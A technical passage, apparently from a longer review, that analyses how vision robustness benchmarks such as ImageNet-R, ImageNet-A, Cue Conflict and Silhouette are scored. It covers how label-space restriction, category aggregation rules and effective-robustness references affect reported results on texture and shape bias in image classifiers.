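The 76.1% is from the 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues, while Hendrycks and colleagues report the other two numbers as error rates. The two groups may not have used exactly the same network, but this hardly affects the comparison. Tripathi and colleagues also report a difference of 40 points for a single ResNet-50, with 76.4% and 36.2%.

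Some papers report the drop as a share of clean accuracy. By that measure ResNet-50 loses 61% of its accuracy with the matched reference and 53% with the mismatched one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses this calculation for ImageNet-R:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The formula approximates a more direct measure, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Computing that share requires a clean and a shifted version of each image, which ImageNet-R doesn't have. The formula tends to give a smaller number. If a model gets 80 of 100 clean images right, it might still get 60 of those right after the change, plus 3 it had got wrong before. It has lost 20 of its 80 correct images, or 25%, but the formula gives (80 − 63)/80, or about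 21%.

The same study compared the two calculations for 36 models on 19 kinds of alteration for which both versions of each image exist. The formula's results were 3.09 points too low on average, but it ranked the models consistently. The size of the error for ImageNet-R is unknown.

### Effective robustness and its reference

Effective robustness, $\rho$, is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy $\beta$ that its clean score would predict. To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $x$ to its log-odds, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, and fit a straight line through the results of ordinary ImageNet-trained models. Converted back to an accuracy, the line becomes

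$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad t = a\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Taori and colleagues call this logit scaling, but these logits describe a model's overall accuracy and are not the scores it gives to classes.

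For example, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 92.0% on the ordinary photographs and 46.8% on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues give its effective robustness as 10.2 points, so the curve predicts about 36.6% for a model with its clean accuracy. This is close to the 36.1% of the plain ResNet-50, which does almost equally well on the ordinary photographs.

A high $\rho$ doesn't guarantee high accuracy. One adversarially trained network in the study has an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R, partly because its low clean accuracy lowers the accuracy the curve predicts. A network trained with AdvProp has an effective robustness of only 7.5 points but reaches 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus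 that of the same model without the special training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues has a relative robustness of −4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

For effective robustness, the choice of reference matters less than it does for subtraction, as long as the same one is used throughout. If every model's clean accuracy is lower over 1,000 classes than over 200, the fitted line shifts to match. Taori and colleagues redrew their plots with accuracy on all of ImageNet as the reference, and their conclusions still held. But if the line is fitted to accuracy on 200 classes and a new model's accuracy on 1,000 is then entered, the expected score will be far too low and the model will look more robust than it is.

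ImageNet-A creates a different problem. Its images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so the curve bends sharply at that network's accuracy. A single straight line would run above the bend and below the results at both ends, making ordinary models near ResNet-50 look fragile and very weak or very strong models look robust. Taori and colleagues instead fit one line on each side of ResNet-50, and found that special training for robustness then made little difference on ImageNet-A.

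Even the corrected curve is sensitive to small errors in clean accuracy just above the bend, where one point of clean accuracy corresponds to at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The clean reference has 50 photographs for each of the 200 classes, or 10,000 in total. At 92% accuracy, its 95% margin of error is about half a point, which becomes a margin of 4 points or more in the expected ImageNet-A accuracy. Some of this error cancels when models classify the same photographs, but a small effective robustness on ImageNet-A is still weak evidence.

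The selection also puts some models at a disadvantage that the curve can't remove. Lu and colleagues combined the predictions of up to 30 separately trained ResNet-50s. Accuracy on ImageNet-A did not rise with the number of networks, but it did rise with the size of a single ResNet. They suggest that adding networks didn't help because the images were chosen to fool a ResNet-50.

### Higher scores on renditions than on ImageNet

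Feuer and colleagues (2023) note that models trained on captions can be more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Taken literally, this would mean that they recognise art better than photographs. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022), reports 76.2% on ImageNet and 87.7% on ImageNet-R for CLIP ViT-L-14, a large version of CLIP.

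The two scores have different label spaces, so the matched reference has to be estimated. One way is to use the odds, the number of correct answers per wrong one. The label-trained ResNet-50's odds rise from 3.2 (76.1/23.9) on all of ImageNet to 11.7 (92.1/7.9) on photographs of ImageNet-R's classes, a factor of about 3.7. Odds work better than percentage points here because a model that is already accurate has few points left to gain. In the experiment with ten sets of 100 classes, CLIP-RN50 gained 25 points on photographs and SWSL-RN50 gained 12, but the odds of both rose by a factor of about 3.9.

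Applying the factor of 3.7 to the scores in the 2022 paper gives these rough estimates:

| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Estimated accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Estimated drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 76.2% | 92% | 87.7% | 4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 63.3% | 86% | 69.3% | 17 |
| CLIP-RN50 | 59.8% | 84% | 60.5% | 24 |
| ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet | 73.3% | 91% | 36.1% | 55 |

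By these estimates, the apparent advantage on renditions comes entirely from the subset, and every model does worse on renditions than on photographs of the same classes. This is least certain for CLIP ViT-L-14, whose drop could disappear if the estimate is off by a few points. For CLIP ViT-B-32 and CLIP-RN50, the estimate would have to be off by at least 17 points.

The large difference between CLIP and ResNet-34 remains after the correction, partly because CLIP's training data contains many renditions, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. Training on captions is not enough to produce high scores on ImageNet-R. One model in the 2022 paper, trained on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, scored 47.9% on ImageNet and 33.1% on ImageNet-R.

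### What papers and leaderboards report

Restricted scoring is common in papers that describe their method in detail. Lu and colleagues use it for ImageNet-A, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses it for both ImageNet-R and the matching photographs. Taori and colleagues also use the same classes for the clean reference as for each shifted test.

Other comparisons divide accuracy on these 200-class tests by ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes. In the 2022 meta-analysis, Feuer and colleagues call a model robust if it keeps at least 90% of its 1,000-class accuracy, averaged over five shifted tests that include ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R alone, CLIP ViT-L-14 scores 115% by this calculation, compared with about 95% using the estimated reference above. The mismatch makes the 90% threshold easier to reach.

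The 2023 study reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In its 100-class tests, it scores ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R only on the 35 classes they share with those 100, but its clean score covers all 100.

The widely used image model library timm is a convenient public source of matched scores. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* points to files with results on ImageNet and several shifted tests for every model in the library that has pretrained weights. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to these files, says that ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have a separate file of clean results for the 200 classes in that test. The drops listed for these two tests are based on the matched results, while the drops for shifted tests with all 1,000 classes are based on the full ImageNet score. Hugging Face records an October 2025 update that added new models and checked the results across several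 versions of the software.

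## Scoring cue conflict and silhouettes over 16 categories or 1,000 classes

Restricted scoring is simple for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R because every class in those tests is also an output of the network, so the scorer only has to ignore the other outputs. Cue Conflict and Silhouette use broader categories, such as "dog". An ImageNet network only has outputs for breeds, such as German shepherd, so the scorer must combine the breeds' probabilities into one number for dogs. Researchers have used three rules for this, which can give different answers for the same picture.

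### How WordNet groups the classes

The 16 categories were first used in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a paper by the group that later made Cue Conflict and Silhouette. The group took them from the 91 everyday categories in Microsoft COCO, a photograph collection.

To link the COCO categories to ImageNet, the researchers used WordNet, a database of English that records which things are kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of shepherd dog, which is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, so the class goes under dog. They did this for every ImageNet class that falls under a COCO category, then kept the categories that were unambiguous and had enough pictures. Of the 16 they kept, five are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are other objects (knife, bottle, chair, oven,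 clock and keyboard).

In their 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues count 227 ImageNet classes in these groups. Dog has 110 of them, nearly half, knife has one, and the other 14 categories have 116 in total. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) counts 118 ImageNet classes below WordNet's entry for dog, so the dog group seems to leave out eight.

The remaining 773 classes belong to no category, and the scorer ignores them. Some are closely related to classes that count. WordNet groups 130 ImageNet classes under canines but only 118 under dogs, and the other 12 include wolves and foxes. If a network's top answer for the silhouette of a dog is "timber wolf", the network is wrong over all 1,000 classes but can still be right over the 16 categories, because the scorer ignores that answer.

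In the 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues, ResNet-50's output for an image of a cat with elephant skin was 63.9% Indian elephant, 26.4% indri and 9.6% black swan. Scoring over 16 categories drops the indri, a lemur, because it fits none of them. Indian elephant counts towards elephant and black swan towards bird, so the answer is elephant, as it would be over all 1,000 classes.

### Sum, average or maximum

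Suppose category $C$ contains $n_C$ classes, and $p(k \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $k$ on image $x$. The three rules give the category these scores:

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{k \in C} p(k \mid x), \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k \in C} p(k \mid x), \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{k \in C} p(k \mid x)$$

The model's answer is the category with the highest score. Two invented pictures show how the rules differ. In both, the probability not listed is spread thinly over classes outside the 16 categories.

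| | Dog classes | Knife | Answer by sum | Answer by average | Answer by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.004 for each of the 110 | 0.10 | Dog (0.44 to 0.10) | Knife (0.10 to 0.004) | Knife (0.10 to 0.004) |
| Picture 2 | 0.60 for German shepherd, almost 0 for the rest | 0.01 | Dog (0.60 to 0.01) | Knife (0.01 to 0.0055) | Dog (0.60 to 0.01) |

In picture 1, the network gives many dog breeds a small probability each, and only the sum adds these up. In picture 2, it gives one breed a probability of 0.60, but the average divides this by 110, so a probability of 0.01 is enough for knife to win.

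*United We Learn Better* (2021) explains that softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive, so the probability of a parent class is the sum of its children's probabilities. In picture 1, the network's probability that the object is some kind of dog is therefore 44%.

The maximum is the closest equivalent of restricted scoring on ImageNet-A. It keeps the 227 outputs, takes the highest and looks up its category. As with restricted scoring, if the network's top class among all 1,000 belongs to the right category, the answer stays right. The sum and the average can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The sum does this if picture 1 shows a knife, changing the answer to dog, and the average does it if picture 2 shows a German shepherd, changing the answer to knife.

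The same group has used all three rules. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* took the maximum. A year later, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues described summing the probabilities. Their modelvshuman toolbox, the software for the 2021 benchmark, uses the average. The methods section of the texture study mentions the WordNet mapping, in which tabby cat counts as cat, but does not state the rule. Anyone recomputing a published score therefore needs to check the code as well as the paper.

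### Why the modelvshuman toolbox averages

Geirhos and colleagues justify the average by how often each category appears in the test. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training pictures per class, so a network trained on it has seen about 110 times as many dogs as knives, and its probabilities reflect this. But Cue Conflict and Silhouette contain as many knives as dogs.

Bayes' rule can correct for the difference. The probability $p(k \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid k)$, which is how likely the image would be if the object belonged to class $k$, times the share of class $k$ in the training set. If that share is the same for every class, $p(x \mid k)$ is simply proportional to $p(k \mid x)$. In the test, each category has a probability of 1/16, which its $n_C$ classes divide equally among themselves. This gives

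$$p_{\text{test}}(C \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k \in C} p(x \mid k) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{k \in C} p(k \mid x)$$

which is the average. The sum is what the same calculation gives if dogs are 110 times as common as knives in the test too.

A network that got no information from a picture might give each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. Summing the probabilities within each category would give dog 0.110 and knife 0.001, and the network would answer "dog" every time. It would get only the 10 dogs among the 160 silhouettes right, which is the chance level of 6.25%. Averaging the probabilities instead would make all 16 categories tie.

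Something like this happened in the 2018 experiments with degraded photographs, which used the sum. As the photographs got more degraded, the networks increasingly gave answers from a few categories, while people spread theirs more or less evenly. ResNet-152 mostly answered "dog" or "bird" when Geirhos and colleagues scrambled the positions of the fine and coarse patterns in an image. Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same network answered "bottle" for almost everything under heavy random noise. Geirhos and colleagues also conclude that class frequency does not fully account for these preferences.

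The derivation assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate, including the small ones. Picture 2 shows how much can depend on whether knife gets 1% or 0.5%. The assumption may be reasonable for ordinary photographs, but it is doubtful for shifted images. In the 2018 experiments, all three networks' confidence rose again at some of the stronger levels of noise and distortion, when it should have fallen. Averaging is therefore the best rule for a network with accurate probabilities, but not necessarily for a real network classifying silhouettes.

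Another option is to give the network a new last layer with 16 outputs and train it. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this for the toolbox because the choice of training images, optimiser and settings could bias the results. In ShuffleNet, a small network, more than half of the parameters are in the last layer, so retraining that layer would replace most of the model. The group had trained 16-output networks from scratch in 2018, on about a fifth of ImageNet, which also had a surplus of dogs. To compensate, they gave each picture a weight inversely proportional to the size of its category. This corrects for category size during training, as the average does afterwards.

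The unequal groups probably don't explain why networks seem to prefer texture. Cue Conflict has as many knives with dog fur as dogs with a knife texture, so a general tendency to answer "dog" adds about equally to the shape answers and the texture answers. It distorts the results for single categories much more than it distorts the overall shape bias.

A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images preferred texture about as strongly as one trained on ImageNet, which also counts against this explanation. Open Images has classes for 15 of the 16 categories, and Geirhos and colleagues used its "computer keyboard" class for the other. This network therefore did not need a group of 110 breeds to represent dogs.

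### Cue-conflict accuracy over the full label space

Kim and colleagues object to any restriction of the label space, whichever rule the scorer uses. They call the restricted answers "distorted predictions" because the network's real answer may be a class that the scorer has thrown away. For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, they report these average accuracies on Cue Conflict:

| Label space | Matches shape | Matches texture | Ratio of shape to both |
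|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | 4% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Restricted | 20% | 30% | 0.40 |

The last column divides the average shape accuracy by the sum of the two averages, for example 4/(4 + 21) = 0.16. By this measure, the restriction makes the networks look far less dependent on texture, because it adds 16 points to shape accuracy and only 9 to texture accuracy.

Some of the increase is due to chance. A random choice among 1,000 classes would match the shape category about 1.4% of the time (227/1,000, divided by 16), compared with 6.25% among 16. The networks' shape accuracy is about three times chance in both label spaces, but their texture accuracy falls from about 15 times chance with 1,000 classes to about 5 times with 16.

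The ratios 0.16 and 0.40 are not averages of the networks' shape biases, and the second one is misleading. Kim and colleagues also list the shape bias of each network in both label spaces. Here are some of the 14 convolutional networks:

| Network | Shape bias, all 1,000 classes | Shape bias, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16 | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 22.2% |
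| AlexNet | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 55.8% | 50.4% |
| Mean of all 14 | 17.1% | 19.5% |

The mean rises by 2.4 points, a tenth of the 24 points that the ratios suggest.

The two sets of restricted figures can't both describe the same networks scored in the same way. A ratio of averages is a weighted average of the networks' shape biases, with each network weighted by its number of matching answers. Thirteen of the 14 networks have a restricted shape bias below 30%, so InceptionV3 would have to supply about half of all matching answers to bring this average to 40%. It could supply at most a seventh, even if all its answers matched a cue, because the 14 networks match a cue in 50% of cases on average.

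The shape biases of the single networks are easier to reconcile with earlier work. ResNet-50's 22.2% is close to the 22.1% in the 2018 texture study, and VGG-16's 11.3% is close to the 11.2% that Hermann and colleagues found. The averages of 20% and 30% look odd by comparison. All four networks that Hermann and colleagues scored over the 16 categories matched the texture in more than 40% of pictures and the shape in fewer than 17%.

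Kim and colleagues don't fully specify how they restrict the classes. In Appendix C.1, they call the restriction "post hoc filtering", meaning that the scorer removes classes after the network has produced its outputs, and they illustrate the effect for 20 networks, including six vision transformers. The caption does not specify whether the scorer takes a sum, average or maximum of the outputs. Elsewhere, they describe the restricted label space as typically the picture's shape and texture classes. With only those two choices, every answer would match one cue or the other, so the shape and texture accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 50%, so the scorer must have allowed other answers.

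The results suggest that restricting the classes greatly changes how often a network matches either cue, but usually changes its shape bias by only a few points. The change in shape bias is sometimes larger. For a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, it falls from 90% over all 1,000 classes to 74% over the restricted set. InceptionV3's shape bias also falls, while networks with a low shape bias see it rise, so in most of these cases restriction moves the score towards 50%. This is probably because the additional answers come from pictures in which neither cue was strong enough to put one of the 227 classes first, which makes the choice between shape and texture closer to random.

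Silhouette scores depend on the label space because a smaller set of classes contains fewer objects with similar outlines. The silhouette of an oven is nearly a rectangle, so "refrigerator" would be a sensible answer over 1,000 classes. Few of the other 16 categories are box-shaped, so a network can get the oven right largely because similar shapes have been excluded. Differences in label space also make studies hard to compare. VGG-19 had the correct class among its top five for 20 of the 40 black silhouettes that Baker and colleagues used, and the ResNet-50 tested by Tripathi and colleagues got 87 of 160 right. Both results are about half, but VGG-19 had five attempts among 1,000 classes (a chance level of 0.5%), while ResNet-50 had one attempt among 16 categories.

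### Should a network get the same choices as people?

The human results exist only for 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues note that an experiment with 1,000 buttons would take too long, and that most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds. If people choose among 16 icons and the network among 1,000 classes, part of the difference in their results will come from the task. A person who thinks the silhouette of a dog looks more like a wolf has to click "dog", and gets credit for it. Counting "timber wolf" as an error for the network would hold it to a stricter standard than the person.

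Differences in procedure have misled researchers making such comparisons before. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average, while the score of computer vision models fell by 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the models lack. But they had selected the crops based on human performance. When other researchers let a machine select the crops, a neural network showed a fairly large drop and people showed a small one.

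Restricting networks to the 16 categories gives them the same possible answers as people, but other differences remain. Before the experiment, participants named all 16 categories aloud, and during practice the screen highlighted the correct one after a mistake. When they saw a vague black shape, they could therefore consider only those 16. A network computes its 1,000 outputs without this information, and the scorer removes 773 of them afterwards. The average rule partly compensates by building in the fact that all categories are equally common. People can also fail to answer in time, which happened in 1.9% of trials in the 2018 experiments and counted as an error, whereas a network always gives an answer.

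Kim and colleagues argue that restricted scoring overstates how much a network uses a cue, and they score their own test over all 1,000 classes. Their objection concerns a different use of the scores. A photo-sorting program built on an ImageNet network chooses among all its classes. If it labels a cat-shaped picture "rabbit", the cat shape did not determine the label the user sees, but restricted scoring may still record a shape answer because cat came second.

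A class seldom comes second out of 1,000 by accident, so the cat's outline, or some part of it, probably did raise the logit for cat. The suggestion that the network did not genuinely recognise the cue in such cases therefore goes too far. The restricted answer is evidence about which of the two cues has more influence on the outputs for these 16 categories, but it is poor evidence about which cue decides the network's answer over all 1,000 classes, especially since three quarters of those answers matched neither cue.

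The restricted score is the right one for testing the claim that people follow shape and networks follow texture, because only that score has a human counterpart. Comparing people with networks on the full label set would need a new experiment in which people could type any name. The full-label score is more informative about how a network behaves in use, provided that it comes with the separate rates for shape and texture.

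## Broad and fine categories: when texture is the useful cue

The choice of classes affects which cues are worth learning, as well as how a network's outputs are scored. A boat and a knife have such different outlines that a network hardly needs surface detail to distinguish them. Two dog breeds may have almost the same outline, in which case the length, colour and pattern of the coat are often the best cues. A network trained on ImageNet has to make both kinds of distinction.

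The 16 categories of Cue Conflict and Silhouette mostly require the first kind. Kim and colleagues point out that the categories come from research on degraded photographs, where large, rigid objects with clear outlines make sense because people can recognise them through heavy distortion. The objects' surfaces are less distinctive. Boats and cars, for example, can both be plain metal. This applies more to the vehicles than to the five animals, since elephant skin, for example, is easy to recognise.

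For their own test, Kim and colleagues picked ten classes that people know mainly by shape, including hourglass, iPod and clock, and ten that people know mainly by texture, including strawberry, cheetah, dishrag and brain coral. People named the texture correctly 87% of the time, compared with 42% for Cue Conflict. Some of this improvement comes from using pictures that show a texture with no competing shape.

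### Classes that a network recognises by texture alone

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, measured how well a network can classify pictures from texture alone across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They made a texture-only version of every ImageNet picture to create a dataset called ImageNet-Texture. They took two patches from each picture, one from the centre, where the object usually is, and one from a random place. The patches were 96 by 96 pixels, or 48 by 48 for small pictures. Software then built a new picture pixel by pixel, copying each pixel from a spot in the patches where the surrounding pixels resembled those already filled in. A picture of a dog, for example, becomes a sheet of fur with some of the background mixed in.

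An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 9.3% of these pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Accuracy varied widely between classes. It was below 2.5%, or at most one correct answer in 50 pictures, for 343 classes and above 50% for 15. The 15 include window screen and rapeseed, which have no well-defined shape. Ge and colleagues also name dishrag and plaque as classes for which texture is the more important cue. None of the 15 belongs to Cue Conflict's 16 categories, so that test cannot measure how well a network does where texture is most useful.

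A model may be able to recognise a class by texture without needing texture to do so. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* tests for that need by comparing two ways of damaging ordinary photographs. One smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges, and the other cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes. Shuffling did more harm than smoothing in 88% of the 1,000 classes, though the exact share depends on how strongly each method damages the picture. The exceptions, where recognition relied unusually heavily on texture, include bath towel, stingray, bolete (a mushroom), American alligator and Chesapeake Bay retriever.

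### Penalising a network for relying on texture

Ge and colleagues also used texture-only pictures in training, to make networks rely less on texture. Their method builds on contrastive learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. Training makes the representations of two altered copies of the same photograph more similar, and those of different photographs less similar. Afterwards, a simple classifier learns to predict the labels from these representations.

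The weakness of this approach is that two copies of a dog photograph share their fur as well as their shape, so the network can match them by fur alone. Ge and colleagues therefore added the texture-only version of each photograph to the pictures that the network must push away. For a photograph with representation $z$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau} + e^{\alpha z\cdot z_t/\tau} + \sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

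$z_p$ represents the other copy of the same photograph, $z_t$ represents the texture-only version, and each $z_n$ represents a different photograph. The products measure similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant. In a network trained without the new term, the average similarity was 0.94 between two copies of a photograph, almost exactly 0 between different photographs, and 0.35 between a photograph and its texture-only version. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes similarity to the texture-only version.

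For most experiments, Ge and colleagues replaced the synthesised textures with mosaics of patches from random places in the photograph. These mosaics are also texture-only but take less computation to make, and they worked better, possibly because the network received new patches each time. Ge and colleagues trained networks with $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 and tested them on Cue Conflict. As $\alpha$ rose, the networks' answers matched the texture less often and the shape more often, and both changes raised the shape bias.

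They then scored each answer about dog photographs in two ways. The coarse score counts any dog breed as correct, while the fine score requires the right breed.

| Dog photographs | No penalty | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right breed | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| Wrong breed, but a dog | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Not a dog | 2.2% | 2.3% |

Nearly all of the 5.3-point loss comes from extra confusion between dog breeds. If any breed had counted as correct, the loss would have been 0.1 points.

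With 100 training classes, the same strong penalty raised accuracy on art. This supports the explanation of Ge and colleagues that the penalty removes surface detail that helps distinguish breeds but matters less for drawings. A strong penalty also makes the original training task harder, and a network with generally worse representations would also lose the difficult distinctions first, but such a network should be less accurate on art as well.

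### The same penalty with 100 and 1,000 classes

Most of these experiments used ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes that takes much less compute to train on. Ge and colleagues also trained on all 1,000 classes, which shows how well the results hold on the full dataset. ImageNet-Sketch, in the last column, is a collection of line drawings that supplied some of the pictures in ImageNet-R.

| Training classes | Penalty | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
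|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 77.88% | 32.92% | 28.24% |
| 100 | $\alpha = 2$ | 79.35% | 34.78% | 31.76% |
| 100 | $\alpha = 3$ | 75.58% | 36.89% | 34.03% |
| 1,000 | None | 67.60% | 27.81% | 17.47% |
| 1,000 | $\alpha = 2$ | 67.92% | 28.95% | 18.58% |
| 1,000 | $\alpha = 3$ | 60.80% | 28.11% | 18.79% |

The mild penalty helped everywhere, so a network can rely somewhat less on texture without losing accuracy. The effect of the strong penalty depended on the classes. With 100 classes, the network gained 4.0 points on ImageNet-R and lost 2.3 on ordinary photographs. With 1,000, it gained 0.3 points and lost 6.8. Ge and colleagues trained each 1,000-class network only once, so the 0.3-point gain could be chance, but the 6.8-point loss is unlikely to be.

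A larger loss is expected if texture matters most for fine distinctions, because a set of 1,000 classes contains many more pairs that look alike. But the number of classes may not be the only cause, since the 1,000-class networks also trained on about ten times as many pictures and compared each photograph with 65,536 others instead of 16,384. The extra comparisons probably don't explain the larger loss, because adding more photographs to the sum in the formula reduces the relative weight of the texture term, which should make the penalty milder.

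Results on "ImageNet-100" are not always comparable, because researchers use the name for different sets of classes. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* describes a version built only from classes that fit into the 16 categories. To balance it, its makers favoured categories with few ImageNet classes, such as knife, over dog, which has 110. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 89.06% on this version, while Ge and colleagues list 86.26% for the network trained with labels on their version.

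More than three quarters of the 1,000 ImageNet classes belong to none of the subset's 16 categories, although the paper calls the subset representative because every class supposedly has a broader counterpart in it. The omitted classes include window screen and rapeseed, and giving dogs low priority removes many of the fine distinctions too. A method that discards texture will therefore seem to lose less accuracy on this subset than on the whole of ImageNet.

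### Training on fewer classes or on broader ones

Two other studies changed the training classes and measured effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues trained networks on 500, 250 and 125 of ImageNet's classes and tested them all on the same 125 classes, using ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's test set. The number of training classes affected accuracy but not effective robustness.

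Removing classes also removes their images, so a network trained on 125 classes sees roughly 160,000 images instead of 1.28 million. Taori and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer images separately, by keeping all the classes and using as little as one thirty-second of the images. Effective robustness again did not change. They caution that subsets of ImageNet may be a poor model of how larger datasets grow, and that extra data may begin to help only once accuracy on ordinary photographs is nearly saturated.

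Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, instead kept the pictures and used WordNet to merge the 1,000 classes into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 groups. They trained networks on these groups, then trained them further on iWildCam, which contains photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras. The shifted test used photographs from cameras not used in training. The score was macro F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false alarms and weights all species equally.

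| Groups in the first training stage | Effective robustness on new cameras |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Highest |
| 232 | Slightly lower |
| 85 and 37 | No further fall |
| 17 | Another noticeable fall |
| 5 | Still well above networks without the first stage |

The two results are compatible because "fewer classes" means something different in each. When Taori and colleagues removed classes, the remaining ones were as narrow as before, so the network still had to tell apart any two terrier breeds left in the set. When Ramanujan and colleagues merged labels, the network was trained on the same terrier images but no longer had to distinguish the breeds. They also ran an experiment closer to Taori's, varying the number of classes while keeping the total at 60,000 images. Using four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference to robustness.

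The studies disagree about how the number of images affects robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues found that using fewer images in the first stage of training lowered robustness, and that with only 5,000 the benefit of that stage roughly disappeared. The results may differ because Taori and colleagues' networks had no second stage of training, or because the studies used different tests. On iWildCam, networks with and without the first stage follow two separate lines, but Ramanujan and colleagues note that this doesn't happen on every dataset. It is therefore unclear how far their findings extend beyond wildlife cameras.

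Neither study measured shape or texture. Another result was that networks first trained only on ImageNet's object classes were about as robust on wildlife as networks first trained only on its animals. Fine labels therefore seem to be useful even when the details they teach have nothing to do with fur. This is evidence against the idea that broad labels hurt because the network never learns about the coats and markings it later needs for 182 species.

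### From ten classes to 1,000

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on ten of the 16 categories: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair and clock. They blurred some training pictures, added speckle noise to others, changed the colours of others and left the rest unaltered. They trained a side branch to predict which change, if any, had been made to each picture, and trained the main network to make that prediction difficult, which discourages it from keeping fine surface detail. The network also compared parts of each picture with learned examples of each class, called prototypes.

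| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With penalty and prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct | 99.06% | 98.16% |
| Conflict pictures, matches texture | 55.11% | 29.73% |
| Conflict pictures, matches shape | 19.11% | 29.82% |
| Conflict pictures, matches neither | 25.78% | 40.45% |

Shape bias rose from 26% to 50%. However, texture answers fell by 25 percentage points while shape answers rose by only 11, so more than half of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue.

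Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.9 points, but the error rate nearly doubled. This figure is the least likely to carry over to 1,000 classes, because the ten categories include no two breeds or species that the network must tell apart, and no dogs. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, penalizing texture barely affected recognition of dogs but clearly impaired identification of their breed. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues call it essential to extend their work to all of ImageNet.

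A gain in shape bias can carry over better from one set of classes to another. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that imitate a child's developing eyesight, starting out blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless. They chose the settings on a dataset with 112 categories, then applied them unchanged to one with 565 and to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Shape bias rose substantially on all three. In the version meant to balance shape bias and accuracy, it rose from 0.32 to 0.82 with 112 categories and from 0.34 to 0.83 with 565.

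That version lost about 4.9% in accuracy with 112 categories and 4.3 points with 565, so the loss here hardly depended on the number of categories. But the 565 categories are broad, at the level of everyday words. Adding five times as many broad categories tests what a network loses without texture less strongly than dividing "dog" into a hundred breeds.

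## Newer experiments on whether networks rely on texture

Shape bias on Cue Conflict measures a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two agree, so this preference doesn't show how much the network needs either cue. Newer experiments also measure reliance, the accuracy a network loses when researchers remove one cue, and ability, the accuracy it reaches with only one cue.

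Suppose a network is equally good at recognising zebras from their stripes alone and from their outline alone. Although it can use both cues, it relies little on either, because it can still recognise a zebra when one is missing. For a picture of a cat with zebra stripes, it still has to answer "cat" or "zebra", and the choice may depend on something as minor as how much of the picture the stripes cover.

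### Objections to the cue-conflict pictures

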